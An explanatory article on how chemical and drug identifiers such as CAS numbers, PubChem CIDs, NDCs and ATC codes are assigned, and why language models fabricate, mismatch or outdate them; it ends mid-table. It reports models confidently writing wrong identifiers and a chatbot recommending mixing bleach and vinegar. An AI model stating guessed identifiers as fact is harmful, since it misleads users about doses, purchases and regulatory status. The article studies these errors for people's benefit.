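# Fabricated and mismatched CAS registry numbers and database identifiers in language-model output

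## How chemicals and drugs get their identifying numbers

Chemical and drug identifiers are short codes that stand for substances and medicines in databases, safety data sheets, regulations and pharmacy systems. The best known is the CAS number, which the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), a division of the American Chemical Society, has issued since 1965. Caffeine's is 58-08-2. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, will produce such a code for almost any substance a user names, but the code often belongs to a different substance or to none. How a code is assigned determines which mistakes are possible and whether anyone can spot them.

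### Why names are not enough

Most substances have several names, which can include a systematic name, a common name and trade names, and CAS gives the resulting confusion as the reason for its numbers. Spelling also varies. The pesticide endosulfan is spelled endosulphan in some regions, and the names of industrial chemicals may be written with or without hyphens and spaces. Baskaran, Chirsir and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Chemical Data in the Environmental Sciences*, point out that all of these variants may be correct. A search for an exact name still fails unless the database has the name in that form.

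A name shared by several substances does more harm than several names for one substance, which are mostly a nuisance. "DDT" normally means p,p′-DDT, but a reader from outside the field could take it for o,p′-DDT, in which one chlorine atom is at a different position on the ring. The flame retardant hexabromocyclododecane is a ring of twelve carbon atoms carrying six bromine atoms, and its common name doesn't specify where the bromines are. Baskaran and colleagues count 77 possible placements. The one regulators usually mean has 16 stereoisomers, which are molecules with the same bonds but a different arrangement in space. These spatial differences can affect toxicity. One mirror-image form of 6PPD-quinone, a breakdown product of a tyre additive, is more toxic than the other.

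Trade names have the same weakness. *PubChem synonym filtering process using crowdsourcing* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that "Lipitor" usually refers to atorvastatin calcium, the salt in the tablet, but that people also use it for atorvastatin alone. The salt's systematic name is unambiguous, but it is 116 characters long and hardly anyone would type it.

The same paper measures the problem in PubChem, a public chemical database that the US National Institutes of Health has run since 2004. In June 2017 PubChem held about 137.6 million distinct names, and some 900,000 of them pointed to more than one structure. That share, under one percent, understates the ambiguity among names people actually use, because 94% of all the names occurred only once, and most of those were catalogue numbers or systematic names written by software. To reduce the ambiguity, PubChem holds a vote among the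 organisations that supply its data, in which a name keeps a structure if at least 60% of them agree on it. After the vote about 278,000 names were still ambiguous, including "Vitamin B12", which still led to 22 structures.

Unlike a chemical name, a registry number is the same in every language, has one spelling, and links all of a substance's synonyms to a single record.

### The CAS number

When CAS scientists find a substance that is not yet in the registry, they add it and give it the next number in the sequence. According to CAS, the number designates only one substance and "has no chemical significance". The registry now holds more than 300 million substances.

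A CAS number has up to ten digits in three parts separated by hyphens. CAS specifies two to seven digits in the first part, two in the second and a single check digit in the third. In caffeine's number, 58-08-2, the final 2 is calculated from the other four digits and helps expose copying errors. Nothing in the number reflects caffeine's atoms, shape or effect on the body, so even a chemist who knows the structure perfectly has to look the number up or remember it.

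CAS makes fine distinctions between substances, so closely related ones often have different numbers. Epinephrine (adrenaline) has three: 51-43-4 for the natural L form, 150-05-0 for its mirror image, and 329-65-7 for the equal mixture of both. Carbon has a general number, and graphite and diamond each have their own, but liquid water and ice share one. The registry also covers substances with no single structure, such as polymers, alloys, minerals and reaction products of variable composition.

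The numbers do contain some accidental patterns. Substances that share the first part of a number generally entered the registry in the same batch, which is why graphite (7782-42-5) and diamond (7782-40-3) have similar numbers. These patterns are not a reliable guide to chemical similarity, since the numbers for the two mirror-image forms of epinephrine share only their format.

CAS numbers have no built-in meaning. *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021* (Jacobs, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an advantage when two databases draw the same molecule differently, because the entries can be matched by number instead of by drawing. But it also means that a wrong CAS number on a third-party website looks exactly like a right one. The full registry requires a subscription. CAS Common Chemistry, the free site that the paper describes, covers nearly 500,000 of the most common and most regulated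 substances.

### PubChem's two numbers

PubChem issues two kinds of number that are easy to confuse. When a supplier, laboratory or other database submits information about a chemical, PubChem creates a Substance record and gives it a substance identifier (SID). Every new submission about a chemical produces another record, as a tutorial from the US National Library of Medicine explains, so a common drug has many SIDs.

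PubChem's software then standardizes the structures in these submissions by checking each one and redrawing it according to uniform rules. It compares the result with the structures already on file. Submissions with the same standardized structure are linked to one Compound record, which has a compound identifier (CID). Acetaminophen, for example, is CID 1983. *PubChem 2025 update* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports totals of 322 million substances and 119 million compounds.

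A PubChem CID identifies a structure, while a CAS number identifies a substance. A Chinese tea extract can have a Substance record in PubChem, but it gets no Compound record because it has no single structure to standardize. Two structures receive separate CIDs if they differ in their bonds, spatial arrangement or isotopes. Sildenafil is CID 135398744, and its citrate salt is CID 135413523.

There are no universal rules for drawing a molecule, and the 2024 paper on PubChem's names calls the uniqueness of its compounds "very subjective". Tautomers, forms of a molecule that turn into one another when a hydrogen atom moves, normally share a CID, but some have separate entries. Data suppliers add to the confusion by sometimes using one name for several structures. The label "124-07-2 (Parent)", which contains the CAS number of octanoic acid, was a name for 25 different structures in PubChem,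 all salt forms of the acid.

### Codes for medicines

Pharmacists need to identify a drug's strength, form (such as tablet or injection), company and package as well as its ingredient. The main drug codes differ in how many of these details they specify.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the **National Drug Code** to identify drugs on the US market. The code currently has ten digits in three segments. The first identifies the firm (the "labeler"), the second the product, including its strength and dosage form, and the third the package. The segments come in three layouts, 4-4-2, 5-3-2 and 5-4-1, so a code written without hyphens can be ambiguous. For example, 1001000101 could be 1001-0001-01, 10010-001-01 or 10010-0010-1. Health insurers use an 11-digit version with a 5-4-2 layout, inserting a zero in whichever segment is short.

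FDA's *Revising the National Drug Code Format and Drug Label Barcode Requirements*, a final rule of March 5, 2026, will replace the three layouts with a single 12-digit one, 6-4-2, when it takes effect on March 7, 2033. Existing codes will keep their digits and gain leading zeros, so 10010-001-01 will become 010010-0001-01. FDA will continue issuing ten-digit codes until then, and its *National Drug Code Format* allows old codes to remain on labels until March 6, 2036. One package can appear in up to three correct forms, of ten, eleven and twelve digits. None of them includes a check digit, because the three segments use every position.

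RxNorm is a US vocabulary that links the drug names used by different hospital and pharmacy systems. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* gives the example of a naproxen 250 mg oral tablet. RxNorm's sources write this drug's name in at least five ways, and RxNorm groups them under one identifying number, 198013. Less specific concepts such as "naproxen" have separate numbers. RxNorm also distinguishes an ingredient (fluoxetine) from its salt (fluoxetine hydrochloride).

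The **Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC)** classification sorts medicines by what they act on and what they are for. The World Health Organization's Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology, in Oslo, assigns the seven-character codes, and each part of a code has a meaning. One substance can have several codes if its uses differ. The centre's *Structure and principles* lists seven for prednisolone, including codes for enemas and eye drops.

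**SNOMED CT code.** SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary for health records that covers diseases and procedures as well as drugs. Its codes have 6 to 18 digits, according to the NHS Data Dictionary's *SNOMED CT CODE*, and end in a check digit. The two digits before the check digit mark the type of entry, but SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* warns that nobody can infer a concept's meaning from its digits.

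**UNII.** The Unique Ingredient Identifier is FDA's ten-character code for an ingredient, made up of letters and digits. FDA's archived page *Substance Registration System* describes the first nine characters as random and the tenth as calculated from them.

### Arbitrary, readable and computed codes

Most of these codes are arbitrary, so they can't be derived from knowledge about a substance. RxNorm's number for a 250 mg azithromycin capsule is 141962, and SNOMED CT's is 324252006. Neither can be calculated from the capsule's properties or from the other number. In the SNOMED CT code, 324252 identifies the capsule, 00 marks the type of entry, and 6 is the check digit. SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits* explains that numbers like 324252 follow the order in which entries join the vocabulary, with gaps.

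The characters in a UNII are arbitrary too. An ingredient's structure determines whether it counts as new and needs a code, but not which characters it gets. Descriptions of the UNII can suggest otherwise. HL7's *Unique Ingredient Identifier (UNII)*, an entry in a directory of health-data standards, calls it an identifier "based on a substance's molecular structure" or on a description.

ATC codes are different because much of the code has meaning. Metformin's code is A10BA02. The A stands for the alimentary tract and metabolism, A10 for drugs used in diabetes, A10B for drugs other than insulins that lower blood glucose, and A10BA for the biguanides, metformin's chemical family. Someone who knows the drug and the classification can work out the A10BA part. Only the last two digits, which separate metformin from other biguanides, have to be remembered or looked up. National Drug Codes are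 between these two types, since one firm's products can share their opening digits, but those digits are an arbitrary number for the firm.

The third kind of identifier is computed, and the most important one here is the InChIKey. Software first converts a chemical structure into an InChI, a line of text that describes the atoms and bonds according to fixed rules. It then compresses that text into 27 characters, including hyphens, in blocks of 14, 10 and 1. The first block reflects the molecule's skeleton, the second mainly its stereochemistry and isotopes, and the last its charge. Nobody has to assign an InChIKey, because anyone with the structure and the software gets the same one. This makes it a good test of whether two records describe the same structure. The key can't be converted back into a structure, so a person who has only the key needs a database to find the molecule. The calculation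 is also far too complex to do by eye, so anyone who writes an InChIKey without running the software is relying on memory, as with a CAS number.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | What one entry denotes | Check digit | Kind of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS number | Chemical Abstracts Service | A substance, with or without a single structure | Yes | Arbitrary |
| PubChem SID | PubChem | One supplier's record of a substance | No | Arbitrary |
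| PubChem CID | PubChem | A standardized structure | No | Arbitrary |
| National Drug Code | FDA | A package of one firm's product | No | Arbitrary, in three segments |
| RxNorm identifier | US National Library of Medicine | An ingredient, or a drug at a given strength and form | No | Arbitrary |
| ATC code | WHO centre in Oslo | An ingredient (or combination) in a given type of use | No | Readable except for the last two digits |
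| SNOMED CT code | SNOMED International | A clinical concept, such as a type of capsule | Yes | Arbitrary except for the type digits |
| UNII | FDA | An ingredient | Yes (a letter or digit) | Arbitrary |
| InChIKey | Nobody; software computes it | A structure | No | Computed |

### How a language model writes a number

A language model processes a CAS number as a series of tokens, which are short strings that may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around it picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Caffeine's number, 58-08-2, might be generated as five tokens (two hyphens and three groups of digits), though models split digits differently.

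No step in this loop consults a registry unless developers have connected the model to a database. The model predicts the check digit too, and may do so without calculating the sum that defines it. General knowledge of medicine can help with the early characters of an ATC code, because a model that has picked up metformin's use in diabetes has some basis for predicting A10. Such knowledge doesn't help with a CAS number, where 08 is likely after 58 because the training text about caffeine contained that sequence, probably many times. Models can still get ATC codes wrong, and Chen, Gamble and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments*, designed their system around the risk that a model writing these codes freely would produce plausible ones that do not exist.

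## Fabricated, mismatched and outdated identifiers

A language model that writes an identifier from memory can get it wrong in several ways. The table sorts these errors by what the registry has on file for the identifier the model gave, not by how close its digits are to the correct ones.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | Breaks the scheme's format or check-digit rule, so it can never be valid | 657-24-8 for metformin, whose CAS number ends in 9 |
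| Fabricated | Has never denoted anything | 9999999-99-5 for any substance |
| Mismatched | Denotes a different substance or product from the one named | 7782-40-3, diamond's CAS number, for graphite |
| Outdated | Was once valid, but the registry has since deleted, replaced or deactivated it | 1081843-15-3 for DDT |
| Wrong scheme | Comes from a different database than the one requested | 14219, a PubChem CID, as a ChemSpider number |

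Every malformed code is fabricated, because no registry can have assigned it, but a fabricated code can also be well formed. For example, 9999999-99-5 has the correct format and check digit, but CAS has not assigned it. CAS issues numbers in sequence and has registered only a little over 300 million substances, and this number is the last of the nearly one billion that the format allows. An invented number from lower in the range looks like a real one, and it is much harder to prove that CAS never assigned it.

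Outdated numbers are the mildest class, because they once denoted the right substance. Baskaran and colleagues give DDT's current number as 50-29-3 and note that the deleted one still appears in databases and publications. Duplicates can arise when CAS registers a product under its trade name before anyone has reported its full structure. Jacobs and colleagues explain that CAS may later find that the product is chemically the same as a substance already on file. CAS Common Chemistry then lists the superseded number on the page for the current one. Official documents can also preserve old numbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) warns in the notes to its list of chemicals requiring export notification that CAS has revised or replaced some of the numbers originally cited. A model may accurately reproduce an outdated number it learned from such a document.

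Wrong-scheme codes are easy to produce because several databases use plain whole numbers. *Metformin hydrochloride*, an entry in the drug database DrugBank, lists the compound as 14219 in PubChem, 13583 in ChemSpider (the Royal Society of Chemistry's database) and 6802 in ChEBI (a European database of biologically relevant chemicals). Without labels, a reader can't tell which database each number comes from. CAS numbers sometimes lose their hyphens and become plain whole numbers as well. J. J. Keller's *Designation of hazardous substances* (2026), a reprint of a US federal table, gives acetaldehyde's number, 75-07-0, as 75070, which a reader could mistake for a PubChem CID.

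A wrong-scheme code also belongs to one of the other classes when read under the scheme the user asked for. As a CAS number, 14219 is malformed, since 14-21-9 has the wrong check digit. As a ChemSpider number, it is mismatched if ChemSpider has an entry with that number and fabricated otherwise. The separate label is still useful because the digits are right and only the name of the database has to change.

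### The same error can have different causes

These classes describe the result, not how the model produced it. Suppose a model has learned nothing about an obscure dye's CAS number and makes one up. The answer is mismatched if the number happens to belong to a solvent and fabricated if CAS has never used it, although the model did the same thing in both cases. A model can also start from the right number and get one digit wrong, which may produce a malformed code. Calling an identifier "fabricated" therefore doesn't imply intent, or even that the model was guessing.

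Other software can cause the same errors. Baskaran and colleagues describe how Microsoft Excel can turn dichloromethane's CAS number, 75-09-2, into the date September 2, 1975. A malformed entry in a spreadsheet may therefore have been correct when the model wrote it.

A fabricated number in an old answer can also become mismatched later, because CAS adds substances every day and may eventually assign that number to one of them. Malformed numbers can't change class in this way.

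### Neighbouring compounds

A mismatch is hardest to notice when the identifier belongs to a close relative of the intended compound, because the relative's name, formula and drawing may all look roughly right.

Salts are a common source of confusion in medicine. Many drugs are bases, and manufacturers often combine them with an acid to make a salt that dissolves or stores better. CAS Common Chemistry's *Metformin* lists 657-24-9 for the diabetes drug's free base, the molecule without the acid. ChEBI's *metformin hydrochloride* lists 1115-70-4 for the salt with hydrochloric acid, as does DrugBank. Acids also form salts. The persistent pollutant PFOS (perfluorooctanesulfonic acid) has lithium and potassium salts, among others, and Baskaran and colleagues note that each salt often has its own identifier.

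A hydrate is a solid with water molecules built into its crystals, while the anhydrous form has none. ChEBI lists anhydrous copper(II) sulfate as 7758-98-7. ZFIN, a zebrafish research database that draws on ChEBI, lists the blue pentahydrate, which has five water molecules for each copper atom, as 7758-99-8 on its page *copper(II) sulfate pentahydrate*. Without their check digits the two numbers are consecutive, so a model that is off by one before the check digit, and then gives the check digit that matches, can produce the other form's number. For cobalt dichloride, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) lists CAS numbers for at least eight hydrates, including the monohydrate (18201-52-0) and the hexahydrate (7791-13-1), and describes its list as incomplete.

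A single stereoisomer is also easy to confuse with its racemate, the equal mixture of two mirror-image forms. The racemate may have its own number, as epinephrine's does. In a study that Baskaran and colleagues cite, the S form of 6PPD-quinone was more toxic than both its mirror image and the racemate.

Isotope-labelled compounds contain heavier versions of some atoms, such as deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. Laboratories use them as reference standards in mass spectrometry. Replacing all six hydrogens in metformin's two methyl groups with deuterium raises the molar mass from about 129 to about 135 grams per mole. The labelled compound reacts in much the same way but usually costs far more.

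A mixture and one of its components can also have similar names. Technical chlordane, an old commercial pesticide, contains chlordane and many related compounds. Baskaran and colleagues cite an analysis that found 120 components. A number for one of them, such as *cis*-nonachlor, does not identify the pesticide. Some entries are less specific than the substance in question. The CAS number 25637-99-4 is for hexabromocyclododecane with unspecified bromine positions, so it does not identify a particular isomer.

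### When is a neighbour's number wrong?

Whether an identifier is mismatched depends on what the user meant by the name, and drug names are often used loosely. CAS uses "metformin" for the base. But ChEBI lists the brand name Glucophage under the hydrochloride, and the laboratory supplier Sigma-Aldrich sells the salt with "Metformin" as a synonym (*1,1-Dimethylbiguanide hydrochloride*). ZINC, a database of compounds for drug discovery, has an entry named metformin hydrochloride that includes the CAS numbers of the base and the salt, plus a third.

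The CAS number of metformin is 657-24-9, and the number of its hydrochloride salt is 1115-70-4. If a user asks only for metformin, 657-24-9 is strictly the correct answer, but a user copying details from a bottle of the hydrochloride needs 1115-70-4. A model can avoid a mismatch by giving both numbers, each with its full chemical name.

Anyone measuring models' error rates has to settle this in advance. A test that accepts only the base's number counts every hydrochloride answer as an error, even where the question was about tablets. A test that accepts any number in ZINC's entry would miss real confusion between the two. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, had a similar problem with band gaps, a property that affects how well a solid conducts electricity. Their automatic checker flagged 116 values as wrong, but 107 of them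 were correct experimental values. They were flagged because the reference database contained calculated band gaps, which are typically one to two electronvolts lower.

One structure can also have two CAS numbers. If CAS has deleted one of them, as with DDT, the deleted number still identifies the right substance, but it is outdated and shouldn't be used in new documents. If CAS has not yet discovered that two of its entries are equivalent, both numbers are current and neither is an error. Whether two records count as the same structure also depends on how they are compared. Baskaran and colleagues report that all five tautomers of the herbicide atrazine have the same standard InChI. Two records that look like duplicates may therefore describe different forms that the InChI doesn't distinguish.

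A drug code can also be mismatched in its level of detail. If a user asks for RxNorm's number for a naproxen 250 mg tablet and the model gives the one for naproxen itself, the drug is right but the code leaves out the strength and the form. The ingredient's number would be better for identifying all patients who take naproxen.

### How much a mismatch changes a dose

For salts and hydrates, molar mass gives the size of the error. CAS Common Chemistry gives 129.16 grams per mole for metformin, and DrugBank gives 165.625 for the hydrochloride. The difference is the hydrochloric acid. The base therefore makes up 129.16 ÷ 165.625, or about 78%, of the salt's mass:

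500 mg × 129.16 ÷ 165.625 ≈ 390 mg

500 mg of the salt contains about 390 mg of metformin base, 22% less than if the label "500 mg" referred to the base. Getting 500 mg of base would take about 641 mg of the salt.

The same ratio applies to solutions. A researcher who wants one litre of metformin at 10 millimoles per litre and uses the base's molar mass weighs out 1.29 g. If the bottle contains the hydrochloride, the concentration is only 7.8 millimoles per litre, and the researcher records the results under the wrong concentration.

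The gap is larger for copper sulfate. Copper has a molar mass of 63.55 grams per mole, the anhydrous salt 159.6 and the pentahydrate 249.7. In 100 g of each there is:

- anhydrous: 100 × 63.55 ÷ 159.6 ≈ 39.8 g of copper
- pentahydrate: 100 × 63.55 ÷ 249.7 ≈ 25.5 g of copper

The pentahydrate contains about 36% less copper than the same mass of the anhydrous salt. Someone who follows a recipe for the pentahydrate but uses the anhydrous salt therefore adds about 56% more copper than intended. That could matter in a treatment for fish or plants, where copper is useful at one concentration and toxic at a higher one.

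The identity of the salt matters to toxicologists who weigh out a PFOS salt, because they need its molar mass to calculate a concentration, and potassium accounts for about 7% of the potassium salt. It doesn't matter in a water sample from the environment because, as Baskaran and colleagues point out, the PFOS has already separated from the metal.

### Where a wrong identifier ends up

A buyer might ask a model for a CAS number and enter it in a supplier's catalogue. If the number belongs to an unrelated substance, most buyers would stop when they saw the unfamiliar name. The error is easier to miss if the number belongs to a closely related compound, because the product looks right. Sigma-Aldrich's listing for metformin hydrochloride gives the salt's full name, formula and molecular weight, so a careful chemist can still correct the calculation. The risk is greater where purchasing software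 passes the number along and the person at the bench receives only a bottle. Mistakenly ordering an isotope-labelled compound or a single stereoisomer can also be expensive, even if it is never used.

Regulatory lists are more complicated, because searching by a substance's correct CAS number doesn't always find the rule that applies to it. The European Union publishes a list of hazardous substances with standard classifications, and reachonline.eu's *Numbering of entries and identification of a substance* reproduces the guidance for reading it. Entries for salts cover both anhydrous and hydrated forms unless the list specifies otherwise, but the CAS number in the entry is for the anhydrous form only. ECHA treats cobalt dichloride the same way. In October 2008 it added the substance, with the number 7646-79-9, to its list of candidates for tighter control because inhaling it may cause cancer.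 The background document also covers the hydrates.

Suppose a company has a bottle of cobalt dichloride hexahydrate and searches for its exact number, 7791-13-1, in a copy of the list that contains only the anhydrous number, 7646-79-9. The search finds nothing. If a model had wrongly supplied the anhydrous number, the company would have found the right entry. A compliance check should therefore search for the hydrate number, the anhydrous number and the name.

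US rules also limit the legal weight of CAS numbers. The federal table that J. J. Keller reprints covers isomers and hydrates of the substances it lists and, according to its introduction, includes CAS numbers only "for convenience of the user". If the number and the common name disagree, the name takes precedence. Another federal rule, reproduced in Lexaris' *40 CFR Part 712*, classes hydrates as mixtures. A wrong CAS number therefore doesn't remove a company's obligations, though it can easily keep the person responsible from noticing them.

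Fabricated numbers are also dangerous when a user checks them against a list of restricted chemicals. A search without results would look like a failure in a catalogue, but most substances are not on a restricted list, so the user may conclude that the chemical is unrestricted.

To predict a chemical's toxicity, a researcher looks up its structure by CAS number and enters it into prediction software, usually as a SMILES string, a line of text that spells out the atoms and bonds. If the number is mismatched, the software can run without error on the wrong molecule. How much this changes the prediction depends on the software and on which related compound the number belongs to. Some programs use simplified structures that omit certain details, which may make two related forms identical. Other programs can give different results even for the same chemical. Baskaran and colleagues report that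 EPISuite, a widely used prediction package, does this when the chemical is written as different SMILES strings. For a compound like 6PPD-quinone, a prediction that ignores stereochemistry can't distinguish the more toxic form from the less toxic one, even if the CAS number is correct.

In medication records, the consequences of a wrong code depend on which detail it changes. A code for another drug could cause an interaction check to run on the wrong medicine. A code for another strength of the same drug makes the recorded dose wrong. In a US National Drug Code, an error in the product segment can change the strength or dosage form, while an error in the package segment may affect only the pack size, which matters more for stock and billing than for treatment.

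Confusing a salt with its base also causes errors. If a tablet contains 500 mg of metformin hydrochloride and the record attributes the 500 mg to the base, the recorded amount of base is about 28% too high. The patient still takes the same tablet, but the error matters if someone later uses the record to calculate a dose or to compare patients whose records follow different conventions.

### Errors that stop the work and errors that pass unnoticed

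Whether anyone notices an error in time matters more than its size. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, describe both noticed and unnoticed errors in systems that let a language model operate chemistry software. When a SMILES string has an unbalanced bracket, the program that reads it fails and the work halts. The system then has to find the fault and try again, which takes time but usually does no further harm. A faulty conversion between formats can instead produce a valid structure for a different molecule. Without a check, the system keeps working with that molecule, and Li and colleagues warn that one undetected error in the third of ten design cycles corrupts all the later ones.

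A malformed CAS number stops any program that tests the check digit. A fabricated number stops a program that needs a record to continue, but not one that treats an empty result as an answer. A mismatched number retrieves a real record, with a structure and safety data, for the wrong substance. An unrelated substance is a larger error, but its name tends to reveal the mistake, whereas a closely related substance may pass several rounds of human review.

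An experiment in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) tested how misidentifying a drug affects later answers, though it used names rather than numbers. The researchers gave language models a drug's SMILES string, asked for its common name, and then inserted each model's answer into questions about the drug's use, target, mechanism and therapeutic class. Two chemistry models, ChemDFM-v1.5-8B and ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, named only 12.0% and 7.1% of the drugs correctly. Their accuracy on the later questions was between 1.4% and 11.4%, even though the prompt still included the structure. The structure was therefore not enough for the models to recover, but these figures alone don't show how much the wrong names lowered accuracy, because a model can also fail when it has the right name.

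Errors are relatively easy to fix once someone detects them. Polat and colleagues tested this with molecular formulas, crystal symmetries and formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements). When their checker flagged an error and supplied the reference value, the models corrected 80% to 97% of the mistakes. But the checker caught only 19% to 94% of errors, depending on the type of claim. Wrong identifiers should also be harder to detect than to correct, since anyone who knows that a CAS number is wrong can easily replace it.

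There is no known documented case of a CAS number, PubChem CID or drug code written by a language model causing an injury, a mistaken purchase or a regulatory breach. This is only weak evidence that such errors are harmless, because a laboratory that gets an odd result from the wrong salt may never trace it to the number, and may have no reason to publish the mistake if it does. In the closest reported case, which involved no identifier, ChatGPT recommended mixing bleach and vinegar, which produces toxic chlorine gas, and withdrew the advice after the user objected, according to the news site Futurism. That user could judge the advice from the names of two familiar household products, which an identifier alone does not provide.

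## Why language models misremember identifiers

CAS numbers are arbitrary, so a model without access to a database can reliably give the correct one only if its training text paired the name with the number, usually many times. If the pair was rare or missing, the model tends to write a number anyway, based on general patterns it has learned about CAS numbers.

Language models learn the format of CAS numbers easily because safety data sheets and catalogues contain so many of them. A model gives the correct opening digits a high probability after the name of a common drug. The format is just as predictable after the name of an obscure dye, but the model spreads the probability over many possible openings, perhaps favouring common ones or those that appeared near similar names. The software still picks one, and the model continues from it even if it is wrong, producing a correctly formatted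 number.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of these errors. Their main example is a birthday, which is as arbitrary as a CAS number. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's day and month of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

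Kalai and colleagues compare a model's errors in writing answers with its errors in judging them. Their hypothetical test contains equal numbers of correct statements and random false ones, and a statement counts as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test, as long as there are many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For an arbitrary fact that never appeared in training, the model's judgements are no better than chance, so half of them are wrong and nearly all its written answers are wrong too.

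A second theorem estimates how common such facts are. It applies to models trained only to predict text, and it holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- N is the number of training examples.
- s is the singleton rate, the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in training, divided by N.
- E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question.
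- δ measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely with how often those answers really occur.

The singleton rate estimates how often a new question will be about something absent from the model's training data. This estimate relies on Alan Turing's idea that if many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

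Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements that pair a substance with its CAS number, and 20 million of them are about substances that appear in no other statement. Then s is 20%. The second term is negligible, because the CAS format allows nearly a billion numbers. The third is about 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18.5% of these questions wrong. This average assumes that the questions mention substances in the same proportions as the training text. The error rate should be far lower for common solvents and far higher for obscure dyes.

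CAS numbers don't fit the theorem's assumptions exactly. Kalai and colleagues assume that each answer is random and independent of the others, but CAS numbers from the same batch can share their opening digits. This might help a model narrow its guess but would rarely supply the whole number. They also assume that the training text contains no errors, but deleted CAS numbers are still in circulation.

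Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of the bound, which left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested that version with facts about 20,000 films. They trained very simple models, which predict each item in a list from the one before it, on samples of 5,000 facts. When a larger share of the facts appeared only once, the models produced more false statements. Duplicating some training examples reduced the false statements but made the models less calibrated. They also found the link between one-off facts and false statements in large language models given the facts in their prompts.

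The theory also explains why invented identifiers look convincing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, distinguish one-off details, which produce unavoidable errors, from recurring patterns such as grammar, which don't. The hyphens in a CAS number follow a recurring pattern, so a model can place them correctly even for a substance it has never encountered, but the digits are one-off details and therefore prone to error.

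### Scoring that favours a guess

These bounds don't make errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent a fact. Developers could also use the training that follows the initial stage to teach models to decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the continued guessing to how developers score models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining, and one gave partial credit.

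They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and the same guess is worth

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points.

Under this rule, declining is clearly better than guessing. The chance of guessing an obscure CAS number correctly is probably below 10%, so the rule would discourage nearly every guess. However, the 2025 paper argues from incentives and doesn't compare models trained under the two scoring rules, so it is unclear how much of the guessing comes from the scoring.

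### The identifier has to appear in print

The best evidence that exposure matters comes from tests on two biomedical vocabularies. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 18,988 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, which covers signs and symptoms of disease, and 4,023 terms for cell components from the Gene Ontology. Both vocabularies identify terms by arbitrary seven-digit numbers, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia and GO:0005634 for the cell nucleus.

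| | Phenotype terms | Cell-component terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct identifiers | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, correct identifiers | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Average appearances of the term in PubMed Central | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average appearances of the identifier in PubMed Central | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Average annotations per term | 14.1 | 209.4 |
| Terms never used in an annotation | 40.4% | 54.4% |

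In PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, the phenotype terms appear almost eight times as often as the cell-component terms, but their identifiers appear only a ninth as often. For example, a paper about ataxia may use the word throughout without giving its identifier, HP:0001251. The models did worse on the phenotype terms than on the cell-component terms.

For terms that no curator had used in an annotation, accuracy was close to zero, at 0.3% for phenotypes and 0.4% for cell components. These figures imply that GPT-4o did much better on annotated terms but still got most of them wrong, with about 15% of phenotype terms and 39% of cell-component terms correct. Some of these errors were forced guesses, because the prompt told the models to return only the code, which discouraged them from declining to answer.

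Hier and colleagues also tested which of nine features predicted a correct answer. Annotation counts and how often the identifier appeared were among the strongest predictors, while the length of the term and its depth in the hierarchy contributed little. The counts are only a proxy for exposure, since the researchers couldn't examine the models' training text. Both models are from 2024, so the pattern is more informative than the error rates.

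Unexpectedly, models did better on phenotype identifiers whose seven digits begin with 000, even after the researchers accounted for the other features. The researchers suggest that the models' tokenizers split these identifiers into more predictable tokens. The effect was negligible for cell components, where 15.9% of identifiers begin this way, compared with 34.0% for phenotypes. Another possible explanation is that the low numbers went to the oldest and most basic terms, which had more time to spread through the web in ways that PubMed Central and annotation counts don't capture.

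### Arbitrary identifiers compared with readable ones

If models can only memorise arbitrary identifiers, training on some of them shouldn't help with the rest. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Generalization* by giving a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, extra training (fine-tuning) on identifiers. They used the same two vocabularies and added gene symbols, which are readable because they resemble the protein's name (TP53 for "tumor protein p53").

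For each vocabulary, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 pairs, with five wordings of each question and 20 passes through the data, so each pair appeared about 100 times. They then tested the model on those pairs and on the remaining ones.

| Task | Correct before | Newly correct, trained pairs | Newly correct, other pairs | Newly wrong, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype term to identifier | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
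| Cell-component term to identifier | 2.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
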